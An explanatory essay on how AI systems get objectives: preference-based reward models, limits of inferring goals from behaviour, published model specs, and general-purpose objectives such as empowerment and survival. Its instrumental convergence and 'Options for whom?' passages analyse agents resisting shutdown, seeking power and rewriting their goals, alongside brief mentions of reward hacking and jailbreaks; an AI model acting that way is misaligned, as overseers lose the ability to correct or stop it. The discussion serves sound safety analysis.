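Developers of language models mostly took the simpler route of asking people to compare answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody can easily write a formula for a helpful answer, partly because it has to be accurate, relevant, polite, as detailed as the situation requires and honest about uncertainty. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, so developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The textbook traces the method from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues to 2022 work on following instructions by Long Ouyang and colleagues.

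The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}$$

where u is an answer's score. If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. An answer that is 1 point ahead should win 73% of comparisons, and one that is 3 points ahead should win 95%. Training works backwards from the choices. If A wins 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Because the scores come from a network, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

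The formula requires raters to have a view on every pair. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that developers commonly discard the pairs a rater can't decide on. They propose letting raters answer "incomparable", as the judge torn between justice and mercy might, and using those answers to infer a vector reward. A car that is faster but less safe than another would then score higher on one entry and lower on the other. This makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, which would guarantee that training can't get stuck on a poor fit.

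### One biscuit, two explanations

Suppose Maya takes a biscuit when she could have had an apple. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Reward for the biscuit | Reward for the apple | How Maya chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Biscuit |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Biscuit |

A robot that accepts the first explanation will buy more biscuits, and one that accepts the second will hide them. The second explanation requires Maya to be wrong about everything, which nobody is. But she may well be trying to give up sugar and failing, in which case hiding the biscuits would help her.

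Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Watching Maya for longer won't show which of the two explanations in the table is right, because they always predict the same behaviour. A robot that picks the wrong reward can also do a great deal of harm. For any policy it follows, there is some reward that fits the evidence under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

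The two explanations are about equally simple, because reversing both the reward and the way Maya chooses adds only a few characters to a computer program. A scientist's usual preference for the simpler explanation therefore doesn't help to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that any realistic account of Maya will be more complex than some useless ones, such as a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A realistic account would have to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

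People infer each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. A designer might assume, for instance, that people who say they regret a choice usually made a mistake. That seems sensible, but observation can't justify it, because expressions of regret are also behaviour. Their theorem therefore rules out learning goals from behaviour without such assumptions, but learning them with some assumptions might still be possible.

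Even a perfect account of someone's mistakes may leave the reward open. Suppose Leo usually walks from the sofa to the kitchen and eats, and we know exactly how random his choices are. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two rewards fit his behaviour equally well:

| Leo's action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the sofa | 0 | 0 |
| Set off for the kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Eat in the kitchen | 10 | 0 |
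| Leave the kitchen without eating | 0 | −10 |

Setting off and then eating is worth 9 under both, and eating is 10 points better than not eating under both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward f that fits a given policy π:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The number λ measures how random the choices are, T gives the chance of each next state s', and v can be any function of the state. Lowering v for the kitchen by 10 turns the first reward into the second. An environment with n states and k actions has nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n unknowns remain, one for each state.

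Changing the environment can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose someone locks the kitchen door, so that Leo ends up back on the sofa whenever he sets off. Under the first reward, he has no reason to get up. Under the second, he will walk to the door and back all evening. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. This method requires knowing how the person errs, so it can't show which explanation is true of Maya.

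Reward models also have to account for people's mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry formula does this by treating inconsistency as random noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgments varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most raters were more consistent than chance. But consistency varied gradually from person to person, so there was no separate group of bad raters for developers to remove.

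### When raters want different things

Pooling comparisons causes a further problem, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose raters differ in how much they value two answers:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than B, although B is worth far more on average. Training then teaches the language model to give answer A. If the minority valued B at only 1, A would also have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them could not distinguish the two.

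*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method that uses only raters' choices between options can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the students who need them.

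When there are more than two options, the learned scores rank them by each option's average chance of beating another. This is a version of the Borda count, so raters, like voters, can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies whether people have less incentive to misreport when they demonstrate their preferences through choices they have to live with, since misreporting then means living with choices they like less.

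Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons still recover the ranking by average value if the differences between raters follow the same pattern for every option. The average isn't always the right target, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences control over everybody's chatbot. Averaging also requires comparing one rater's 10 with another's 1, which raises Harsanyi's problem of how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

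*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or a real difference in values, so developers who treat the minority's choices as mistakes may be wrong. It cites a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which preferences about AI answers depended on the person and the context.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used for each pair. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

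| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model rates each answer by a score near the bottom of that answer's range, so an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other gets a low rating. It ranked harmful answers higher about half as often as the single-score model trained on both kinds of data, but was slightly worse at rating helpfulness. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot to see whether it would behave better.

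*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can give an answer a distribution of scores with several peaks, one for each camp of raters. In tests against repeated human ratings, it produced several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the uncertainty that arises when a reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. It gives unreliable scores less influence on training. Across three datasets, this reduced reward hacking and improved the final models compared with standard training.

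Comparisons alone may not be enough to fit a distribution of rewards. If people prefer answer A to answer B 69% of the time, B may be slightly worse with little disagreement, or much worse on average with a lot of disagreement, because doubling both the average gap and the spread leaves the 69% unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels for single answers, such as "good", "normal" and "bad", and proves that these labels can distinguish the two cases. Existing datasets lack such labels, so it takes them from other reward models or AI judges, which only estimate what people think.

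Developers can also keep a separate reward model for each person, as LEMUR did for its teachers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) makes this more efficient by learning a small set of shared reward functions and giving each rater their own weights on them. One rater might put 80% of the weight on the first function and 20% on the second, while another does the reverse. Later stages filter these models democratically and form a jury from them. The method is only a proof of concept so far, and the jury still needs a voting rule, so developers still face the choices that Arrow's theorem forces on any group.

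### Principles, rubrics and scores

Leading AI companies now publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one of them, the Model Spec, which sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some rules are firm, such as not helping anyone make a bomb, while users can override defaults such as tone. For cases in between, the document lists factors to weigh. For example, a model acting on someone's behalf should prefer reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, but also finish the job quickly.

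OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs more instruction than "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They are supposed to follow the chain of command.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar role for Claude models and describes itself as the final authority on their intended character. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

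Written principles can influence training without being turned into a reward score. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a model criticises its own answers in the light of written principles and rewrites them, and developers then train it to produce the improved versions. The second phase does use a score. A model picks which of two answers fits the principles better, those choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning maximises the reward model's score (TDWI, 2026). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the current constitution both to generate training data and to rank responses. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe, so readers can't tell from it how much of the document is turned into a score.

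Other kinds of training use scores more directly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the dominant way to train reasoning models and agents is to reward results that a program can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. For work that is harder to check, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have AI judges rate each answer against it. An answer that two judges rate 1 and 5 out of 5 gets the same average as one they both rate 3. *Judging the Judges* (2026) handles strong disagreement by replacing the disputed answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt, so that training neither encourages nor discourages the disputed answer. This is reasonable when the judges are unreliable, but if they disagree because the criteria conflict, the model learns nothing from the cases where it most needs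 guidance.

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, expect instructions in ordinary language to replace handmade rewards. Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions from descriptions of tasks. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks. But the robots still learned from a scalar reward, which a language model designed instead of a person. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could produce very different rewards, because it might mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or helping each other.

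Turning a firm rule into a score can also weaken it, for the same reason that no accident penalty gives safety strict priority. Even if a grader gives 0 to any answer that breaks the rule, a model that breaks it once in 1,000 answers can have a higher average score than one that never does, if its other answers score slightly higher.

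## Which objectives have been proposed that would serve almost any goal?

A household robot that works for ten years will meet tasks its makers never thought of, so a reward for one task can't guide everything it needs to learn. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such an agent should pursue something that would help with almost any task. Researchers have proposed several such general-purpose objectives, including options, variety, knowledge and survival. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists a related requirement for agents that never stop learning, which is to acquire reusable skills before any task reward makes those skills useful.

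### Means that suit many ends

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable goal-directed system would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that explores galaxies both need energy.

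Keeping options open helps with most goals because it leaves more of them achievable. Suppose a corridor forks, with one room on the left and three on the right, and an agent can't turn back after the fork. If the room it needs is equally likely to be any of the four, going right is best in three cases out of four. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries. But real goals aren't picked at random. If an owner's slippers are in the left-hand room, a robot sent to fetch them gains nothing from having access to the three on the right.

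Agents don't automatically converge on these means. Omohundro argued that an agent will preserve its goals because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this argument and shows that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current goal. A robot vacuum that instead judged the future by whatever goal it would have then could get a high score by rewriting its goal to reward standing still.

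Omohundro and Bostrom described, partly as a warning, what agents would do as a means to some further goal. The proposals in this section make such means the objective. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, an agent given a small reward for reaching a stepping stone stayed there forever. An agent rewarded for having options might similarly collect them and never use any.

### Situations nobody foresaw

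Another argument for general-purpose objectives is that designers can't anticipate the future. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) borrow the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, for example, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention.

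Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world stays the same after training and that each practice run has no effect on the next. A robot trained this way may wear out its motors to go slightly faster, because the wear hardly matters within one run. Discounting also makes an agent nearly indifferent to events far in the future. If a robot discounts by 1% a minute, a disaster 24 hours away counts about one two-millionth as much as one happening now. Researchers have methods for handling risk, but Lehman and colleagues point out that the designer still has to choose the range of environments, how bad each outcome is, and how cautious to be.

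Evolution works without such choices. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes of North America from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and thrived. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to a process they call diversify-and-filter, in which evolution keeps producing new ways of living and those that can't cope with new conditions die out. The mussels make evolution look more robust than it is, because few people notice the species that die in ballast tanks. Even trilobites, which lasted for over 200 million years, went extinct. Lehman and colleagues also accept that language models trained on very broad data can handle many everyday situations without special provision for the unforeseen.

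### Empowerment

Is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with this question, and expect most people to say yes even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, turns this preference for being prepared into a number:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

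Here s is the current state, A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity when they calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

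If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. It is lower when the results depend partly on chance.

| Robot's situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| It can reliably reach any of four rooms | 2 bits |
| It aims for one of four rooms, but half the time ends up in the next one round | 1 bit |
| It ends up in a random room whatever it does | 0 bits |
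| It is stuck under the sofa | 0 bits |

In the second case, the robot can reliably choose only which of two pairs of rooms it ends up in, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that maximises empowerment avoids traps and death because both limit the outcomes it can choose between.

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment in a maze of 100 squares, where an agent could move in four directions or wait, giving 3,125 possible sequences of five moves. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where those sequences led to only 11 different squares, to 5.52 bits, where they led to 46. Squares with high empowerment were also closer on average to the rest of the maze, so looking five moves ahead revealed something about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues note that this can't hold everywhere, since conditions beyond the fifth move may be completely different.

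*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) uses empowerment to design an agent that has no reward signal. The agent has internal needs, such as energy, and can become permanently trapped if it fails to meet them. It compares plans by how much each would increase its empowerment and chooses the goals that bring the largest gain. It seeks food because starving would leave it with no options.

The forum post *Reward is not necessary* quotes a passage explaining Ringstrom's objection to adding up rewards. In some video games, a player can carry at most 999 coins, so a designer who rewards every coin collected will overvalue any beyond the limit. Ringstrom's agent treats the contents of its wallet as part of the state of the world, so it can recognise that the wallet is full and plan to spend the money on a later task. An ordinary reward function could also handle the limit if the designer put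 the wallet in the state and rewarded only coins that fit.

### What counts as a different outcome?

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense. In another of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, an agent could push a box around a grid. When its sensors detected the box's position, empowerment was highest near the box, because the agent could produce a greater number of distinguishable results there. When they didn't, every square had the same empowerment, although the agent could still push the box. So the designer who picks the sensors also influences where the agent will go.

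Suppose a robot vacuum has a sensor for scuffed walls. The robot can leave a clean wall as it is or scuff it, but it can't repair a scuffed wall. Empowerment therefore gives it a reason to leave clean walls alone, which a reward for dirt collected does not. For the same reason, empowerment favours leaving a dirty floor dirty, unless the robot can tip the dirt out again afterwards.

Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. If it looks one step ahead, an agent in a tiny cell may have the same empowerment as one in an open field. If it looks 100 steps ahead in the maze, the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is about 6.6 bits everywhere and gives no guidance. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Long horizons also take a lot of computation,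 since five actions give about 95 trillion sequences of twenty moves.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. For example, if all the dirt is at the end of a narrow passage, a cleaning robot that maximises empowerment has no reason to go there.

### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, want agents to use their options as well as keep them. Their maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for doing unlikely things and ending up in unlikely states:

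$$R = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ln\!\left[\pi(a_t \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)^{\beta}\right]$$

π is the probability that the agent would choose the action it took, and p is the probability of the state that followed. The weights α and β determine how much each kind of variety counts. If α is 1, β is 0 and the agent picks at random among nine moves, it earns the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, at each step. If it has only one possible action, it earns nothing.

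This objective can make an agent head for food or a charger without any reward for getting there. Suppose a robot has enough battery for three more moves, its dock is three moves away, and each random move earns 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering at random until the battery dies earns a total of about 6.0. Going straight to the dock earns nothing for three moves, but the robot can then wander indefinitely, which brings the total to about 16.0.

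The researchers compared such agents with agents that maximised a simple reward, which was for food in the first simulation below and for staying alive in the others.

| Simulation | Maximising occupancy | Maximising reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, each with food | Explored all four rooms | Spent most of its time near one food source |
| A mouse, a cat and some food | Lured the cat round an obstacle in both directions about equally often | Went clockwise up to 90% of the time |
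| A cart with a pole balanced on it | Swung the pole from side to side as if dancing | Kept the pole nearly upright |
| A four-legged robot | Walked, jumped and spun | Often stayed in one place |

The agent rewarded for variety unsurprisingly behaved more variably, and the experiments didn't test whether it would be better at a task assigned later. The agents' ability to also focus on a single goal is more impressive. When energy was low in the four rooms, the agent went almost directly to the food.

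In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When β was 1, the agent left it open almost all the time, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. But the pet moved at random and the objective rewarded the resulting variety, so the agent might have opened the fence just as often for a wind-up toy.

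In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that these agents avoid death only because of how the researchers simulate it. A simulated agent that dies has one action and stays in one state forever, whereas a real body falls apart and its matter can then be arranged in far more ways. Death should therefore attract an agent that only maximises variety, unless the designer has already decided what counts as the agent and what as its surroundings.

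### Surprise, knowledge and novelty

Noise can distract agents that seek variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. The more weight an agent gave to unlikely states, the more time it spent in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get back to the food from it.

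*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar objective, curiosity, which rewards an agent for errors in its predictions. A robot with this objective could end up staring at a television that shows random static, because it would never learn to predict the next image.

Knowledge-seeking agents, which Laurent Orseau proposed in 2011, are meant to find out how their world works. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter later extended them to worlds with chance events, using this measure:

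$$\text{information gain} = D(\text{beliefs after} \,\|\, \text{beliefs before})$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot thinks a closed door is equally likely to hide a step or a ramp. Looking behind it provides 1 bit of information the first time and nothing after that. A fair coin toss is also a 1-bit surprise, but if the robot already knows the coin is fair, it learns nothing from the result about how the world works. The measure therefore solves the television problem, but it doesn't stop the robot from damaging things to learn about them, such as taking apart the owner's piano to see what is inside.

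Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, applies to a population of agents. It scores each new behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar ones already seen:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, x_i)$$

One measure of a robot's novelty is the average distance from where it finishes to the three nearest earlier finishing points. If those points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, its novelty is 2. In a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads to a dead end, agents rewarded for getting closer to the exit can get stuck there, while rewarding them for finishing somewhere new can eventually get one of them out.

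A search that rewards only novelty can keep finding new ways to fail, so Lehman and Stanley also proposed a minimal criterion that a behaviour must meet to get any credit for novelty. For instance, a robot vacuum might have to get back to its dock before the battery runs out. This resembles Simon's satisficing, because the robot gains nothing by exceeding the standard.

*Enhanced POET* (2020) provides evidence that an indirect search can be more effective than a direct one. POET invents obstacle courses, trains simulated walkers on them, and moves walkers between courses. It keeps new courses only if they are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Training methods that failed when researchers applied them directly to the hardest courses succeeded as part of this process. The paper compares this to the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than attempts to heat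 food. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* proposes using novelty search to find new goals and ordinary optimisation to pursue them.

### Staying alive

An agent has to survive to do almost anything else, so survival is a candidate for a general-purpose objective. But an agent, like an animal, can't learn from its own death, so it needs warnings such as pain. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, point out that the agent will then try to avoid pain, which isn't always the way to stay alive. They conclude that specifying a good objective is very hard before the agent has any intelligence to interpret it.

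Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, also criticises handmade rewards, and derives one from the probability of staying alive:

$$r_t = \ln P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If a robot has a 90% chance of surviving one step and an 80% chance of surviving the next, its chance of surviving both is 72%. The rewards for the two steps are the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.8, about −0.11 and −0.22, and their sum is the logarithm of 0.72. Because the rewards add, an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise their total.

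The total reward can still favour the wrong plan when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan offers a 50% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to lead to certain survival or to a 20% chance of it. The second plan has the better overall chance of survival, 60%, but a lower average reward, −0.80 compared with −0.69. This is consistent with Yoshida's description of the reward as maximising a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability.

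Someone also has to supply the survival probabilities. In Yoshida's test, a simulated robot was safest with its battery at 60% and had only about a 20% chance of surviving the next step when fully charged. These probabilities give a reward of −(E − 60)²/1000 for battery level E. The test shows that the method works, but the reward is still designed by hand, like any other.

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the idea that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. In one version, an agent picks the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

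$$G_\pi = D\big(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, P(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big]$$

The first term is the gap between the observations the agent expects under a policy, Q(o | π), and the ones it prefers, P(o). The second is the average ambiguity of the observations, so a policy scores worse if it takes a robot to places where its sensors are unreliable.

Suppose the robot prefers its battery gauge to read "charged" 90% of the time. A policy that achieves this has a gap of 0, and one that achieves 50% has a gap of 0.74 bits. A policy that keeps the battery charged all the time has a gap of 0.15 bits, because the objective is to match the preferred frequencies. Kiefer notes that in practice these preferences can work much like an ordinary handmade reward, although some versions of the theory use the agent's general model of the world instead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved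 that, with discounting and no chance events, the free-energy agent in their comparison was equivalent to one that earns 1 point for each step it stays alive.

### Options inside the agent

Zhou and colleagues worry that power over one environment may be useless in another. In Minecraft, an agent might build a wooden fortress suited to a particular forest, then find itself in a desert. Knowledge of building methods and materials would still help it there. They therefore propose representational empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its own knowledge:

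$$\text{RepEmp}(Z) = \max_{\omega} I(Z'; \omega \mid Z)$$

Z is the agent's current library of knowledge, ω is a sequence of operations on it, such as combining or altering items, and Z′ is the library that results. The agent can turn a good library into many different ones and predict the results.

Their example is an agent that learns to play melodies using small programs. They estimate the empowerment of three possible libraries.

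| Library | Distinct results | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "down" | 6 | 2.59 bits |
| "Move", which covers both directions, and "repeat" | 18 | 4.17 bits |
| A neural network that generates melodies, and "repeat" | 21 | 3.64 bits |

The last library can produce the most results, but it loses 0.75 bits because many changes to the network have unpredictable effects. The estimate averages over all the changes the agent could make, whereas the formula uses the best mixture of them. That mixture mostly changes the predictable part of the network, and with it this library also scores 4.17 bits. The example therefore doesn't show that the measure ranks tidy programs above a powerful but erratic network.

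Zhou and colleagues worked out the example by hand, without training an agent. They point out that the result depends on which operations the agent can use and on the measure of difference between two pieces of knowledge. They suggest that agents might eventually learn both.

### Do people seek options?

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that animals with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they don't claim to have conclusive evidence. The best-known test with people is a 2023 study by Franziska Brändle and colleagues of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Players tended to choose combinations that seemed likely to succeed, as well as ones that seemed likely to produce objects with many further uses. The preference for useful objects disappeared in a version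 without recognisable objects, where players couldn't draw on their knowledge of the world.

The sample is large, and the second result suggests that players were thinking about what each object could do. But the goal of the game is to discover objects, so a player who only wanted to find as many as possible would also look for versatile ingredients. The study shows that people value options as a means in one setting, but doesn't establish that they value options for their own sake.

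In 2025, Aly Lidayan and colleagues compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a simple game based on Minecraft. People who made more progress tended to have more empowerment and to visit more varied states. Information gain was not consistently related to progress. These findings are correlational, and progress may itself raise empowerment by giving players more options. Gershman's expected prediction error can also explain why people try new things, without assuming that they want control.

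### Options for whom?

An agent that seeks options for itself has a reason to seek power. Suppose a robot can bring about any of 16 outcomes in the next hour if it stays on, but only one if its owner switches it off. By avoiding its owner, it keeps 4 bits of empowerment. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell expects agents that maximise their own empowerment to pursue wealth, influence and immortality, among other things. He favours agents that empower others instead.

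Salge and colleagues describe Philippe Capdepuy's work on worlds shared by several such agents. In some cases, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it, as might happen with two robots and one charger. In others, all the agents end up with plenty, even though each maximises only its own. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) treats maximising empowerment as a version of Nietzsche's will to power, but argues that it could also lead agents to care for others.

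Some critics doubt that intelligent machines would seek power. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that the argument from instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. This may be a good reason to doubt that a system built for another purpose would start to pursue power, but it is much less reassuring about a system whose designers have made control over its surroundings the objective.

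### Are these designer's rewards too?

Each of these objectives gives the agent a number to maximise or minimise, using a formula that people chose. Zhou and colleagues complain that curiosity and similar motives still leave an agent maximising a scalar. The same complaint applies to their own proposal, because the part of the system that manages the library receives representational empowerment as its reward. The formulas also leave much for the designer to decide.

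| Objective | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Sensors, actions and how far to look ahead |
| Maximum occupancy | The two weights, the discount factor and what counts as death |
| Knowledge-seeking | The theories the agent considers and how likely each is at first |
| Survival | The chance of staying alive in each state |
| Free energy | The preferred observations |
| Novelty search | How to measure difference, and the minimal criterion |
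| Representational empowerment | The operations, and how to compare pieces of knowledge |

Some of these objectives cannot be expressed as Markov rewards. Under a Markov reward, some fixed routine is always at least as good as choosing at random. Under the occupancy principle, an agent with nine safe moves does best by choosing among them at random, and a fixed routine earns nothing for its actions. Empowerment cannot be expressed as a Markov reward for the same reason as Skalse and Abate's modal tasks, which is that it concerns what an agent could do.

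A comment on *Reward is not necessary* argues that rejecting reward doesn't mean rejecting the idea that an ideal agent maximises expected utility. The response is that we can't represent an agent that always seeks more empowerment as maximising any quantity over its lifetime. That goes too far, since we could represent the agent as maximising a reward for doing whatever it does anyway. But "it seeks empowerment" is a more useful description, because it lets us predict that the agent will avoid traps.

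Defenders can also argue that a general-purpose objective leaves the designer with fewer decisions. The formula for empowerment doesn't change when a robot gets new wheels, and Klyubin and colleagues thought it could apply equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status or the sugar around a bacterium. This is a real advantage over writing a new reward for every task. However, while the general-purpose objective prepares the agent to learn quickly, someone still has to specify what it should do, such as clean a floor. In Zhou and colleagues' design, a second part of the system uses the library to carry out each task, and it still maximises a reward for that task.

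A designer also has to choose between general-purpose objectives, because they can conflict. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a proof by David Abel about empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can control its surroundings, and plasticity, which is roughly how much its experience can change what it does. Abel showed that the two are mirror images and that no agent can maximise both at once.

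Lehman and colleagues would leave more of these choices to diversify-and-filter, a process they also see in science and market competition. Engineers who copied evolution, which had no designer, would still have to decide what their machines must survive. If a manufacturer released many kinds of robot vacuum and kept only those that sold well, the survivors would be good at attracting buyers, which is another proxy for a clean floor.

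## Can widening people's options stand in for what they value?

A household robot that doesn't know whether its owner is heading for the kitchen, the study or the garden can still help by moving a chair that blocks the way to all three. Some researchers would build assistants on this principle, to increase people's ability to reach their goals without learning what those goals are. Nobody would then have to write a reward for the assistant or infer one from behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare such an assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome.

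### Why long-term plans look alike

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't have to learn a detailed model of people's values, because "it simply needs to empower us".

The argument starts from instrumental convergence. Suppose Priya loves opera and Tom loves football. Each can spend a bonus on a treat worth 10 points today, or on a training course that will raise their income enough to buy 1 point's worth of extra tickets every year, starting next year. If they discount by 10% a year, the course is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, so both should take the treat. If they discount by 5%, it is worth 19 points, so both should take the course. The less they discount, the more they should give up for the course, even though they would spend the extra income on different tickets.

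Cannell generalises this to whole plans:

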